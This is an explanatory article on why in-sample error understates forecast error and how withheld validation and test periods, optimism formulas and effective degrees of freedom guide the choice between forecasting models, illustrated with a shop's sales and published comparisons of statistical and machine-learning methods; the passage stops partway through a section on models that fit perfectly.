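# In-sample error and withheld validation periods in choosing forecasting models

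## Forecasting models, in-sample error and the three periods of data

A forecasting model is a formula or computer program that uses the data available at one time to predict a value for a later time. Shops use such models to order stock, and grid operators use them to schedule power stations. Nearly all of them contain adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a forecaster sets by matching the model to past observations. The forecaster usually also has to choose between several models, and a close match to the past is not a good enough reason to pick one. *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, starts by pointing out that the errors left over after fitting are a poor measure of the errors to expect from real forecasts.

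### Series, rows and lags

A time series is a sequence of observations in order of time, such as a product's sales in each month. Every forecast has a forecast origin, the last moment whose data it may use, and a horizon, the number of steps from the origin to the moment being forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast from origin $t$ at horizon $h$ as

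$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{X}_t$ stands for all the data available at $t$, $\theta$ for the parameters, and $g$ for the form of the model, which may be anything from a straight line to a neural network. A model that does well one step ahead need not do well far ahead. Over one step the latest ups and downs of the series may matter most. Over 400 steps, to take their example, those may be irrelevant, and trend and season matter instead.

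Many fitting procedures need the series in the form of a table. Each row holds some past values, the lags, together with the value that followed them, the target. Lag 1 is the value one step before the target, lag 2 the value two steps before. With two lags, the series 12, 15, 14, 18, 17 becomes three rows:

| Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 14 |
| 15 | 14 | 18 |
| 14 | 18 | 17 |

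An autoregression is a regression of the target on its own lags. With $p$ lags, a series of $n$ observations yields $n - p$ rows, because the first $p$ values do not have $p$ earlier values to use as predictors. Using twelve lags, a natural choice for monthly data, therefore removes a year of rows. A row can also include other columns, such as the calendar month, a price, or the date.

A local model is fitted to one series. A global model is fitted to many series and has one set of parameters for all of them. The rows from every series go into a single table, but the forecast for each series still uses only that series' lags. A retail chain with a thousand products could fit a thousand local models or one global model. Pretrained forecasters extend the global approach. Their developers fit a large network to a huge collection of series, and users then apply it to their own series.

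### Error measures and fitting

Write $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ for the difference between an observation and the model's value for it. The two commonest ways to average such errors over $n$ observations are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2$$

MSE and MAE can rank the same forecasts differently. For example, suppose a model forecasts the same number $c$ for every month, and sales over five months are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60. Setting $c$ to the mean, 20, gives an MSE of 400 and an MAE of 16. Setting $c$ to the median, 10, gives an MSE of 500 and an MAE of 10. For any set of numbers, the mean minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error.

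Choosing $c$ in this way is an example of fitting, which means keeping the form of the model fixed and searching for the parameter values that minimize the average error over the rows. For a linear model with squared error, algebra gives the exact minimum. Fitting a neural network takes many small steps that reduce the error, and the search may stop before it reaches the minimum.

A fair comparison fits all the candidate models using the same error measure and evaluates them by that measure. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that train only the proposed method on absolute error, train its competitors on squared error, and then rank them all by mean absolute error (MAE). It is less clear how much harm this does, because they also report experiments by Koutsandreas and colleagues in which a mismatch between the measures used for fitting and evaluation made no significant difference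 to accuracy.

MAE is in the units of the series and MSE is in their square, so averaging either one over a product that sells in thousands and one that sells in dozens makes little sense. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, expresses each absolute error as a percentage of the average size of the observed and forecast values. The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, divides a model's MAE by the MAE of a one-step-ahead naive forecast on the data used for fitting. A naive forecast repeats the last value. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE as the standard measure for comparisons across many series.

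### Training, validation and test periods

In-sample error is a model's average error on the observations used to fit it. Forecast error, also called out-of-sample error, is its average error on later observations not used to fit or choose it. The forecaster wants a small forecast error but can compute only the in-sample error when fitting the model.

For an autoregression, in-sample error and error on a withheld period also measure performance on different tasks. In-sample errors are normally one-step errors, because every row contains the true preceding values. A forecast made in December for the following December cannot use the true values for the eleven months in between, so it usually uses the model's own forecasts for those months.

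Hegger, Kantz and Schreiber, in *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, give two possible reasons for a forecast error well above the in-sample error. The first is overfitting, which means fitting noise (the part of each observation that nothing in the model's inputs could have predicted) as if it were a pattern that will recur. Their remedy is a model with fewer parameters. The second is that the series may be non-stationary, meaning that its behaviour changes over time. If a rival shop opens next door, for example, sales forecasts will fail even from a model that fitted no noise, and cutting parameters will not help. A large gap between the two errors therefore does not by itself prove overfitting.

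Flexible models, also called complex models, are the most prone to overfitting because they can follow many different patterns, including noise. Within one family of models, the number of parameters is a reasonable guide to flexibility. It can mislead across families, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that a simple count represents the complexity of machine-learning models badly. Simpler methods include exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe it and other simple approaches as less prone to overfitting than more complex methods, and still valuable for that reason.

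Fitting a model adjusts the parameters within a given form, while choosing a model compares forms that the forecaster has already fitted, such as a model with two lags and one with twelve, or a straight line and a network. To keep these steps separate, forecasters divide a series into three consecutive periods: training, validation and test. They fit every candidate on the training period, compare the fitted candidates on the validation period, and use the test period only once, to evaluate the model they chose.

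A separate test period is needed because the validation data have already been used to choose the model. The chosen model may owe part of its lead to luck in those particular months, so its validation error is no longer strictly a forecast error. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasts for smallholder farmers, gives a cautionary example. A group trains a model on data from 2000 to 2020 and shows that it predicts extreme rain in 2021–2025, which the group describes as a held-out test set. A funder pays to distribute the forecasts, and in operation they turn out much worse than the evaluation indicated. Under the paper's standard, developers should describe precisely how they separated training from test data and disclose any model selection or fine-tuning they did on the test data.

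Usage varies between authors. Many textbooks divide a series into only training and test data, and forecasters often call both the validation and test periods "out-of-sample".

### Sixty months of sales

Suppose a shop has recorded the monthly sales of one product for five years, giving sixty observations. It is the end of December in the fifth year, and the owner needs forecasts for the next twelve months, so the horizons run from 1 to 12. The forecaster has three candidate models and fits each by minimising the MSE. The models predict sales from the date rather than from lagged sales, so all sixty months can serve as targets.

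| Candidate | What it contains | Parameters, fitted to 60 months | Fitted to 48 | Fitted to 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a level and a slope | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Seasonal line | the straight line plus 11 month effects | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bending line | the seasonal line, with a slope that may change in all but 15 of the months | 58 | 46 | 34 |

A month effect is a fixed amount added in the same month each year, such as January. Twelve months need only eleven effects because the level covers the remaining month. The bending line always has two fewer parameters than the training period has observations. The 48-month column applies when the forecaster withholds the fifth year for validation, and the 36-month column applies when the forecaster withholds the fourth year for validation and the fifth for testing.

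The forecaster would normally also compare the candidates with a benchmark that has no parameters to fit. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the seasonal naive forecast for a seasonal series, which here repeats the sales of the same month a year earlier. Fitting a candidate's parameters is justified only if it forecasts more accurately than this benchmark.

A plot is among the weakest evidence for choosing which candidate should forecast next year, though it is the most tempting. The bending line would look superb because it would run through or very near almost every point. Hewamalage and colleagues show how plots can mislead, using a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus noise. A naive forecast, updated at every step, appears to follow the series closely because the eye notices the small horizontal distance between the two lines, but the error is the vertical distance.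 They recommend using plots for sanity checks and error measures for choosing a model.

The remaining question is which data to compute the errors on. Only sixty months of data are available, and the plan that would waste the least data is to fit the three candidate models to all sixty months and choose the one with the lowest in-sample error.

### Why the larger of two nested models always fits better

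The plan fails because the three candidate models are nested. A model is nested in a larger one if fixing some of the larger model's parameters, usually at zero, makes the two identical. The seasonal line becomes the straight line when all eleven month effects are zero, and the bending line becomes the seasonal line when every change of slope is zero.

Now consider what fitting does with the seasonal line. It searches every combination of level, slope and month effects for the one with the smallest MSE. Among those combinations is the best straight line, with its eleven zeros, so the search can never end with anything worse than that. If any other combination does better, even by a hair, fitting will take it. In symbols, with $Q$ for the in-sample MSE, $\theta$ for the parameters the two models share and $\gamma$ for the additional ones,

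$$\min_{\theta,\,\gamma} Q(\theta, \gamma) \;\le\; \min_{\theta} Q(\theta, 0).$$

Adding parameters leaves the in-sample error unchanged only if their best values are exactly zero, which practically never happens with noisy data. Suppose that January is actually an ordinary month for this product, but by chance the five Januaries lie 6, 1, 4, −2 and 6 units above the fitted straight line, an average of 3. The squares of these errors sum to 93. Adding a January effect of 3 changes the errors to 3, −2, 1, −5 and 3, which reduces the sum of squares by 45, to 48. Refitting the other parameters at the same time can only lower the total further. The model will then add 3 units to its forecast for next January, even though January is an ordinary month.

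A larger model cannot have a higher in-sample error than a smaller model nested within it, provided some conditions hold. Both models must be fitted to the same rows, which fails if one uses more lags and so loses its first targets. They must be compared on the measure that fitting minimised, since a larger model fitted by MSE can have a higher in-sample MAE. The search must also reach the minimum, which training a neural network does not guarantee. No such rule applies to models that are not nested, such as a straight line in time and an autoregression, though the more flexible of the two will usually have the lower in-sample error.

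When the conditions hold, as they do for the shop, in-sample error ranks the bending line first, the seasonal line second and the straight line last, barring exact ties. The forecaster could have known this order before the shop sold anything. It would be the same for a product with a strong Christmas peak and for one whose sales were pure noise around a line, so it can't help distinguish the two.

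Errors on later months can, because the larger model has no built-in advantage there. Clark (2000) starts from this contrast in *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?*, which compares forecasts from nested models. If the additional parameters have no predictive value, the smaller model's forecasts should have an MSE no higher than the larger model's. If they do have value, the larger model should forecast better. To make this comparison, the shop's forecaster would have to withhold some of the sixty months from fitting. The alternative is to fit on all sixty and add to each candidate's in-sample error a penalty for its parameters, large enough to offset how much 13 or 58 of them reduce that error by fitting noise.

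## Why fitting makes in-sample error smaller than forecast error

Setting such a penalty requires knowing how much a given number of parameters can lower the in-sample error by fitting noise. For simple models, a short calculation gives this amount. The calculation also shows that fitting noise raises the error on later data, which further widens the gap between the two errors. Statisticians call the expected size of this gap optimism.

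### One parameter

*A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models* (Hansen, 2010) starts with a model that forecasts the same value for every month. Fitting the model by squared error sets that value to the training average. Suppose the true mean of a product's monthly sales is 20, which the forecaster does not know, and five months of sales are 23, 18, 22, 25 and 17. The fitted value is their average, 21. The squared errors sum to 46 around 21 and 51 around 20, so the fitted value's total squared error on these five months is 5 lower than the true mean's.

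Suppose the next five months are 19, 24, 16, 21 and 20, which average 20. The squared errors sum to 34 around the true mean of 20 and to 39 around the fitted value of 21. The fitted value's total is 5 higher than the true mean's, whereas it was 5 lower in the months used for fitting.

To see how general this is, write $\mu$ for the true mean, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise, $\bar{y}$ for the average of the $n$ training observations and $\bar{y}^*$ for the average of $n$ new ones, $y_1^*$ to $y_n^*$. On the training data, fitting lowers the sum of squares by

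$$\sum_{i}(y_i-\mu)^2-\sum_{i}(y_i-\bar{y})^2 = n(\bar{y}-\mu)^2.$$

The average of $n$ independent observations has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the right-hand side is $\sigma^2$ on average. On the new data, using $\bar{y}$ instead of $\mu$ raises the sum of squares by

$$\sum_{i}(y_i^*-\bar{y})^2-\sum_{i}(y_i^*-\mu)^2 = n(\bar{y}-\mu)^2-2n(\bar{y}-\mu)(\bar{y}^*-\mu).$$

The quantity $n(\bar{y}-\mu)^2$ appears again, but here it is added to the sum of squares. The product after it averages zero because the new noise is independent of the old. On average, fitting one parameter therefore lowers the in-sample sum of squares by one noise variance and raises the sum on an equally long new sample by the same amount. The fitted mean can still forecast a particular new sample better than the true mean does. If the five new months had averaged 22, the forecast of 21 would have had a smaller sum of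 squares than the true mean.

If the model is correct and the sample is large, fitting $k$ parameters lowers the sum of squared in-sample errors by about $k\sigma^2$ on average, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and raises the sum of squared forecast errors by about the same amount. Dividing by the $n$ observations, the in-sample MSE is about $\sigma^2 k/n$ below the noise variance and the forecast MSE is about $\sigma^2 k/n$ above it.

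### Exact figures for linear regression

The large-sample result becomes unreliable when $k$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$, which is common with monthly data. For linear regression there are exact formulas, and Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, derive them in an appendix. They assume that the target is a linear combination of $k$ predictors plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that every row, old or new, has predictors drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution. Then

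$$\text{in-sample error}=\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right),\qquad \text{forecast error}=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n-k-1}\right).$$

The in-sample formula has a geometric explanation. The $n$ noise values can be treated as one point in $n$-dimensional space. Varying the regression's coefficients can produce any point in a flat $k$-dimensional region, so least squares fits the part of the noise in that region and leaves the rest as residuals. The noise has an average squared length of $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, and the residuals keep $n-k$ of the dimensions, so their average squared length is $(n-k)\sigma^2$. Dividing this by $n$ gives the formula.

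The forecast error is the sum of $\sigma^2$ from new noise and a second term from errors in the estimated coefficients. For a new row of predictors $x_0$, the second term equals $\sigma^2 x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_0$, where $X$ is the table of training predictors. Averaged over Gaussian predictors, it is $\sigma^2 k/(n-k-1)$.

For 60 months and a noise variance of 1, the formulas give these values:

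| Parameters | In-sample error | Error on new outcomes at the old predictor values | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.03 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 6.56 |

The third column comes from an imaginary experiment that Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, use to take the forecast error apart. It keeps the 60 rows of predictors as they are and draws new outcomes for them. (They call the result in-sample prediction error, which is easy to confuse with in-sample error.) Here the gap is $2\sigma^2 k/n$, symmetric around the noise variance as in Hansen's example. Moving to new predictor values adds

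$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{k+1}{n-k-1}.$$

This addition is negligible with 2 parameters but accounts for most of the error with 50. When there are almost as many parameters as observations, some combinations of the predictors hardly vary in the training data, so least squares estimates their effects very badly. A new row may have a large value of one of these combinations.

Every row of the table assumes a correct model with the same noise, so going from 2 to 12 parameters means adding ten useless predictors. If the ten predictors instead have some value, leaving them out raises the unexplained variance from 1 to $v$. With Gaussian predictors, the two-parameter model then has a forecast error of $v(1+2/57)$, which equals the larger model's 1.26 when $v$ is about 1.21. At that point the in-sample error is 1.17 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one, nearly a third lower,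 even though the two models forecast equally well.

Correlation between the predictors does not change these averages, but the predictors' distribution can. In simulations with 100 observations and 50 predictors, Rosset and Tibshirani found the formula for the added error very accurate for Gaussian and uniform predictors, but the true addition was considerably larger for predictors that often take extreme values. Advertising budgets and rainfall may well be such predictors. If the true relationship is not linear, new predictor values can increase the error further, by an amount the formula does not include. Rosset and Tibshirani also prove that, for least squares, moving to new predictor values never reduces the average error, whatever the shape of the relationship.

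The shop's candidates use the date as a predictor, and next year's dates all fall after the training period rather than being random draws from the past five years. An error in the slope adds most to forecast error there. Using the next twelve months' dates in the expression for coefficient error gives the two-parameter straight line an average forecast error of 1.09, compared with 1.04 in the table.

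Autoregressions follow the formulas only approximately, because each observation serves first as a target and then as a lag, so the rows are not independent. *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* uses $\sigma^2 k/N$ as the approximate error added by estimating $k$ lags, where $N$ is close to the number of rows. The theory is harder when forecasters predict the continuation of the training series, as nearly all do, because the future values then depend on some of the noise that shaped the estimates. In a numerical check reported in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, the error of the correct autoregression was roughly halfway between the in-sample and out-of-sample errors of the fitted one. That agrees with fitting lowering the in-sample error and raising the out-of-sample error by about $\sigma^2 k/n$ each. It is weaker support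 for applying the lower half of the table to autoregressions, since the correct model's error of 1 is well below the halfway point there.

### Why the best fit among many models is suspect

Hansen's main result is stronger than the results so far, which concern averages over many possible samples, because it applies to the sample at hand. In the example of the mean, $n(\bar{y}-\mu)^2$ is both the amount by which using the fitted mean instead of the true one lowers error in the training data and the amount by which it is expected to raise error on a new sample of the same length. Given the training data, this expected increase depends only on how much overfitting occurred in that sample, not on the average amount. Hansen proves that the same one-to-one relation holds in large samples for a broad class of models and error measures.

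For a correctly specified model, he also gives the spread around this expectation. Let $\eta$ be how much better the fitted parameters fit the original sample than the true parameters do, in units of the noise variance. On a new sample of equal length, the fitted parameters' advantage over the true ones is approximately normal with mean $-\eta$ and variance $4\eta$. The fitted parameters therefore fit the new sample better than the true ones about 31% of the time if $\eta$ is 1, and about 2% of the time if $\eta$ is 16.

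A forecaster who knew $\eta$ could simply subtract it, but computing it requires the true parameters. Only the total fit is observable, and Hansen splits that total into

$$\text{observed fit}=\text{genuine quality}+\text{ordinary noise}+\text{deceptive noise}.$$

Genuine quality is how well the model would fit on average with the best parameter values. Ordinary noise is the effect of luck in the sample on the fit at those same values. For example, even a mediocre model has small errors in a quiet year. Deceptive noise is the excess fit $\eta$ that comes from adjusting the parameters to this sample. It improves the model's observed fit but worsens its expected fit on new data, which is genuine quality minus deceptive noise.

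This matters most when a forecaster compares many similar models. A quiet year lowers all their errors by similar amounts, so ordinary noise has little effect on the ranking. If their genuine quality is also similar, they differ mainly in deceptive noise, and the model with the best observed fit probably has the most deceptive noise.

Hansen illustrates this with an extreme case. The target is pure noise with variance 1. Each model has one predictor, unrelated to the target, and one estimated slope. Always predicting zero, which is the best anyone can do here, would give an expected sum of squared errors of 100 on both the training data and an equally long new sample. The next table shows average sums of squares when the forecaster keeps the best-fitting model, and in the last column when the forecaster keeps the worst-fitting one. (Hansen's own table subtracts a constant of 2 from every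 model's fit; the figures here add it back.)

| Models compared | Best fit, training data | Best fit, new data | Worst fit, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.00 | 101.01 | 101.01 |
| 5 | 97.24 | 102.81 | 100.08 |
| 10 | 96.24 | 103.84 | 100.02 |
| 20 | 95.15 | 104.94 | 100.00 |

Each additional candidate lowers the in-sample error of the best-fitting model and raises its forecast error. Choosing a model at random would give an error of about 101 on new data, regardless of the number of candidates. Choosing the worst-fitting model does even better, because its estimated slope is closest to zero and the true slope is zero.

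When models differ a lot in quality, observed fit reflects the difference, and a forecaster who chose the worst-fitting model would end up with a bad one. The example shows what happens when the real differences are small compared with the noise in the fit, which is likely when there are many near-identical candidates.

Hansen finds a similar pattern in 131 US macroeconomic series. A benchmark model forecasts each series twelve months ahead from its current value and an index that summarises all the series. A larger model adds whichever of 260 predictors most improves the fit for 1960–1994. Among nine prominent series, the extra predictor necessarily lowered the in-sample error for all nine, but it raised the error on later data for seven. The worst case was unemployment, where the in-sample error fell from 1.02 to 0.55 while the later error rose from 0.26 to 0.56. Some of the increase in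 later errors may reflect changes in the economy after 1994. But across all 131 series, larger improvements in fit tended to be followed by worse later results, as the theory predicts.

### Effective degrees of freedom

Counting parameters works for least squares with a fixed list of predictors, but not for a moving average, which has no coefficients to estimate, or for a neural network whose training stopped early. A more general formula uses the covariance between each observation and its fitted value.

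To derive it, take one training observation $y_i$ with fitted value $\hat{y}_i$, and imagine a new outcome $y_i^*$ at the same predictor values. Expanding the squares gives

$$(y_i^*-\hat{y}_i)^2-(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 = (y_i^*)^2-y_i^2+2\hat{y}_i(y_i-y_i^*).$$

The old and new outcomes have the same distribution, so their squares cancel on average. What remains is twice the average of $\hat{y}_i(y_i-y_i^*)$. The new outcome has the same mean as the old one and is independent of the fitted value, which makes this average equal to the covariance of $y_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$. Averaging over the training data gives

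$$\text{optimism}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(y_i,\hat{y}_i).$$

Patil and colleagues attribute the result to the statistician Bradley Efron. It requires no assumption about the kind of model, although it applies only to squared error and to new outcomes at the old predictor values. Dividing the sum of covariances by the noise variance gives the effective degrees of freedom,

$$\text{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(y_i,\hat{y}_i),$$

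so that optimism equals $2\sigma^2\,\text{df}/n$. For least squares with $k$ predictors, df is exactly $k$. For the model that always forecasts the mean, raising one observation by 1 raises its fitted value by $1/n$, and the $n$ contributions add up to 1. A model that fits every observation exactly has df equal to $n$, whatever its form.

Suppose a forecaster smooths the shop's sixty months of data by replacing each value with the average of the five months centred on it. Each observation has a weight of one fifth in its own fitted value, so the smoother has about 12 effective degrees of freedom, ignoring the ends of the series. Its optimism at the old predictor values is the same as that of a regression with 12 parameters.

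The number of effective degrees of freedom can also be far smaller than the parameter count. Ridge regression adds to the squared error a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them towards zero. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models for stock market returns, one with 1,000 predictors and a very large penalty, the other with 15 predictors and no penalty. The larger model has about 1 effective degree of freedom, because the penalty keeps all its coefficients except the intercept close to zero. The smaller one has 16, one for each predictor and one for the intercept. At moderate penalties, each independent direction in the predictors counts as $d^2/(d^2+z)$ of a parameter, where $d^2$ measures how much the training data vary in that direction and $z$ is the strength of the penalty, so a direction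 with $d^2=z$ counts as half a parameter.

Choosing a model by its fit also uses degrees of freedom. In Hansen's example with twenty candidates, fitting all twenty and keeping the best can be treated as one procedure. The covariances between the observations and the procedure's fitted values add up to the average reduction in the training sum of squares, from 100 to 95.15. The procedure therefore has about 4.85 effective degrees of freedom, although the selected model has only one slope. A forecaster who reports only that model's parameter count leaves out most of the degrees of freedom used in choosing and fitting it.

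For a complicated model, the covariances rarely have a closed-form formula. The statistician Charles Stein showed that if the noise is Gaussian and the fitted values change smoothly with the data, df equals the expected sum of the derivatives $\partial\hat{y}_i/\partial y_i$. A forecaster can approximate each derivative by raising one month's sales slightly, refitting the model, and dividing the change in that month's fitted value by the change in sales. Sixty months of data require sixty refits. Calculating optimism from df also requires an estimate of the noise variance, and any percentage error in that estimate causes the same percentage error in the optimism.

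The old predictor values remain a limitation, as the regression table showed. Patil and colleagues therefore propose another measure, which matches a model's whole gap between in-sample and forecast error, including the effect of new predictor values, to that of a least-squares regression. If a network fitted to 60 months had a forecast error that exceeded its in-sample error by 0.46 times the noise variance, it would have 12 degrees of freedom, because a regression with 12 predictors has the same gap. The measure can describe how flexible a model is, but calculating it already requires an estimate of the forecast error.

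### Gaps that fitting does not cause

All these derivations assume that the new data come from the same process as the old. When the process changes, optimism is only part of the gap. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, break down the expected gap in squared error for a linear model with $k$ parameters, fitted once to $m$ observations before small breaks in the process. The gap is the sum of the rise in the noise variance, a term that grows with the square of the change in the true coefficients, and $2\sigma^2k/m$ from overfitting.

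With 12 parameters and 60 observations, overfitting adds 0.4 noise variances to the gap between in-sample and forecast error. A rise in the noise variance from 1 to 1.4 would add just as much, and comparing the errors would not distinguish the two causes. Dropping parameters helps only against overfitting. If the coefficients have changed, refitting on recent data may help. If only the noise has grown, the same point forecast may still be the best available, but its stated margin of error needs revising. Rossi (2021) points out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting ability to vary over time.

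Giacomini and Rossi built a statistical test for forecast breakdowns, which they define as cases where a model's forecast error is significantly larger than its in-sample error. In simulations with only 50 training observations, the test detected breakdowns too often in processes that had not changed, partly because of overfitting. Subtracting an estimate of the effect of overfitting substantially improved the test. They applied their method to US inflation forecasts based on unemployment and found some evidence of a breakdown, which they linked to the volatility of inflation and to changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour.

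When a series becomes easier to forecast after the fitting period, the change can hide the optimism of in-sample error, just as a series that becomes harder to forecast can create the appearance of optimism. Unemployment became much easier to forecast after 1994, yet the error of Hansen's larger model was about the same in-sample (0.55) as later (0.56). The benchmark's error on the same later months was 0.26, less than half as large. Comparing the two models on the later data therefore reveals a problem that the small gap between the larger model's own errors does not.

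Another of Hansen's experiments nearly isolates the effect of fitting. He split monthly US interest rates for five maturities, from 1960 to 2008, into odd and even months instead of early and late years, so that slow changes in the economy would affect both halves about equally. The models were autoregressions in which each rate depends on past values of all five, and he measured fit by the log-likelihood, for which higher is better. In the unrestricted model, increasing the lags from 1 to 12 raised the fit to the odd months from 2,875 to 3,253 when he estimated the parameters on those same months. When he estimated them on the even months, the fit to the odd months peaked at 2,874 with 2 lags and fell to 2,699 with 12. With 12 lags, each rate has 61 coefficients to estimate from about 290 months. The two halves are not fully independent, because each month's lags include months from the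 other half, but changes in the economy are unlikely to explain such a steady decline.

The remaining cause is the mismatch between an autoregression's one-step in-sample errors and forecasts up to twelve months ahead. Suppose sales, measured as deviations from their mean, follow $y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$ with a noise variance of 1, and suppose the forecaster knows the coefficient 0.8 exactly. Nothing has been fitted, so there is no optimism. The one-step error variance is 1. At horizon $h$, the noise of all the intervening months accumulates, and the error variance is

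$$1+0.8^2+0.8^4+\dots+0.8^{2(h-1)}=\frac{1-0.8^{2h}}{1-0.8^2}.$$

The figure at twelve months is 2.76, and the average over horizons 1 to 12 is 2.37. Someone who compared that average with the one-step figure could easily mistake the difference for severe overfitting and start removing lags from a model that is exactly right.

Giacomini and Rossi avoid the mismatch by assuming direct forecasts, in which each row of the training table pairs the target with predictors from $h$ steps earlier, so the in-sample errors have the same horizon as the forecasts. A forecaster who prefers to fit one step ahead can start twelve-step forecasts at many dates inside the training period, without refitting, and average their errors by horizon. In the example, this would give an in-sample error of about 2.76 at twelve months, and the apparent overfitting would disappear.

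## Flexible models that fit the past closely and how well they forecast

A flexible model's in-sample error is often too optimistic to trust, but the model may still forecast better than a simpler one. It may fit noise and also capture a real pattern that the simpler model misses, and the benefit of capturing the pattern can outweigh the harm from fitting the noise. Whether it does depends on how noisy and how long the series is. For models flexible enough to fit every observation, it also depends on which of many perfect fits the fitting procedure selects.

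### Fit and accuracy on 1,045 monthly series

In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) recorded the in-sample and forecast errors of eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods. They used 1,045 monthly series, mainly from business and economics, from an earlier forecasting contest called the M3 Competition. They withheld the last 18 months of each series and fitted the methods to the rest, one series at a time. The study's ranking of methods is now out of date, but its figures on fit and accuracy are still instructive. The table shows them for eight of the eighteen methods.

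| Method | How it forecasts | Fit error (%) | One-step forecast error, sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | neural network built from bump-shaped functions | 1.66 | 9.57 |
| CART | tree that sorts rows into groups and forecasts each group's average | 1.74 | 10.28 |
| LSTM | neural network that carries a memory from step to step | 1.84 | 11.67 |
| MLP | basic neural network | 2.11 | 8.39 |
| ETS | exponential smoothing with an automatic choice of form | 2.30 | 7.12 |
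| ARIMA | autoregression that can also use past errors and differences | 2.59 | 7.19 |
| KNN | average of what followed the most similar past rows | 3.30 | 11.49 |
| Naive 2 | last value, adjusted for season | 3.66 | 8.58 |

The three methods with the closest fit in this table forecast much worse than ETS and ARIMA, which fitted less closely. However, KNN had a poor fit and nearly the worst forecasts, so the order is not simply reversed. Across all ten machine-learning methods, the rank correlation between fit error and forecast error is about −0.4, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Without KNN it is about −0.9. Because removing one method changes the correlation so much, it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it clearly gives no support to choosing the method with the closest fit.

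The two error columns use different measures, so subtracting one from the other does not give the optimism. Fit error is the MSE divided by the square of the series' mean, so for a single series, a fit error of 2.11% means a typical miss of about 14.5% of the mean, which is larger than the MLP's 8.39% forecast error. A simple recurrent network, not shown in the table, ranked fifth among the ten machine-learning methods on sMAPE but second on MASE. RBF, CART and LSTM did badly on both.

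Makridakis and colleagues also applied a power transformation and removed seasonality and trend for the machine-learning methods, but they report only the transformation for the statistical methods in the table. They chose the machine-learning preprocessing by how accurately the MLP then forecast the withheld months, which should have helped the MLP. They measured that accuracy by MASE, so the sMAPE figure is not the MLP's best. Different preprocessing would have given it an sMAPE of 7.96%, still higher than ARIMA's 7.19%.

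In one case in their trials of different treatments, a closer fit also came with better forecasts. Removing the seasonal pattern before fitting the MLP lowered its fit error from 2.80% to 2.10% and its sMAPE from 9.15% to 8.16%. Seasons recur, so this was an improvement in what Hansen calls genuine quality. Removing a straight-line trend as well lowered the fit error to 2.01% but raised the sMAPE to 9.56%. In-sample error fell both times, so a forecaster could not have told from it that the second step made the forecasts worse.

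Makridakis and colleagues suggest overfitting as one reason for the poor forecasts. ARIMA's software penalises extra parameters, while the MLP simply trained for up to 500 iterations, which may be too many for one series and too few for another. Overfitting is plausible because, with five lags, their design gives the MLP eleven hidden units and 78 adjustable weights, and the training periods were only 63 to 108 months long.

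### Longer series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, replied that using such short series had predetermined the outcome. They took 90 series from several fields and cut each to 1,000 observations. They fitted five statistical and five machine-learning methods to the first 18 observations, forecast the nineteenth, added it to the training data, and repeated this until the series ended. At each step they ranked the ten methods by error, then averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

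The statistical methods did better while training samples were no longer than those in the M3 data, but the machine-learning methods overtook them with more data. The regression formula from the previous section gives a similar pattern. With 78 parameters, errors in the estimated coefficients add 3.7 times the noise variance to the forecast error when there are 100 rows, but only 0.08 times when there are 1,000. A neural network is not a linear regression, and its training may stop long before it has used all 78 weights, so these figures only indicate how strongly the error added by flexibility depends on sample size.

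The reply by Cerqueira and colleagues supports only a narrow conclusion. Averaged over all sample sizes, the best machine-learning method had a mean rank of 5.11 and ARIMA 5.26, a small difference among ten methods. For forecasts up to 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods caught up as samples grew longer but did not pull ahead, and ARIMA had the best average rank. The reply left out neural networks, so it does not show whether the LSTM or RBF network would have recovered with more data. Neither study included global models or pretrained forecasters.

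### When every candidate fits perfectly

Makridakis and colleagues let KNN average between two and ten similar past rows. Had they allowed a single neighbour, its fit error could have been zero, and KNN would have gone from nearly the worst fit in the table to the best. A one-nearest-neighbour forecaster finds the past row most similar to the present one and forecasts whatever followed it. When the forecaster applies it to its own training data, the row most similar to each row is that row itself, so the method returns the observed target every time. (The exception is a pair of identical rows with different targets.)

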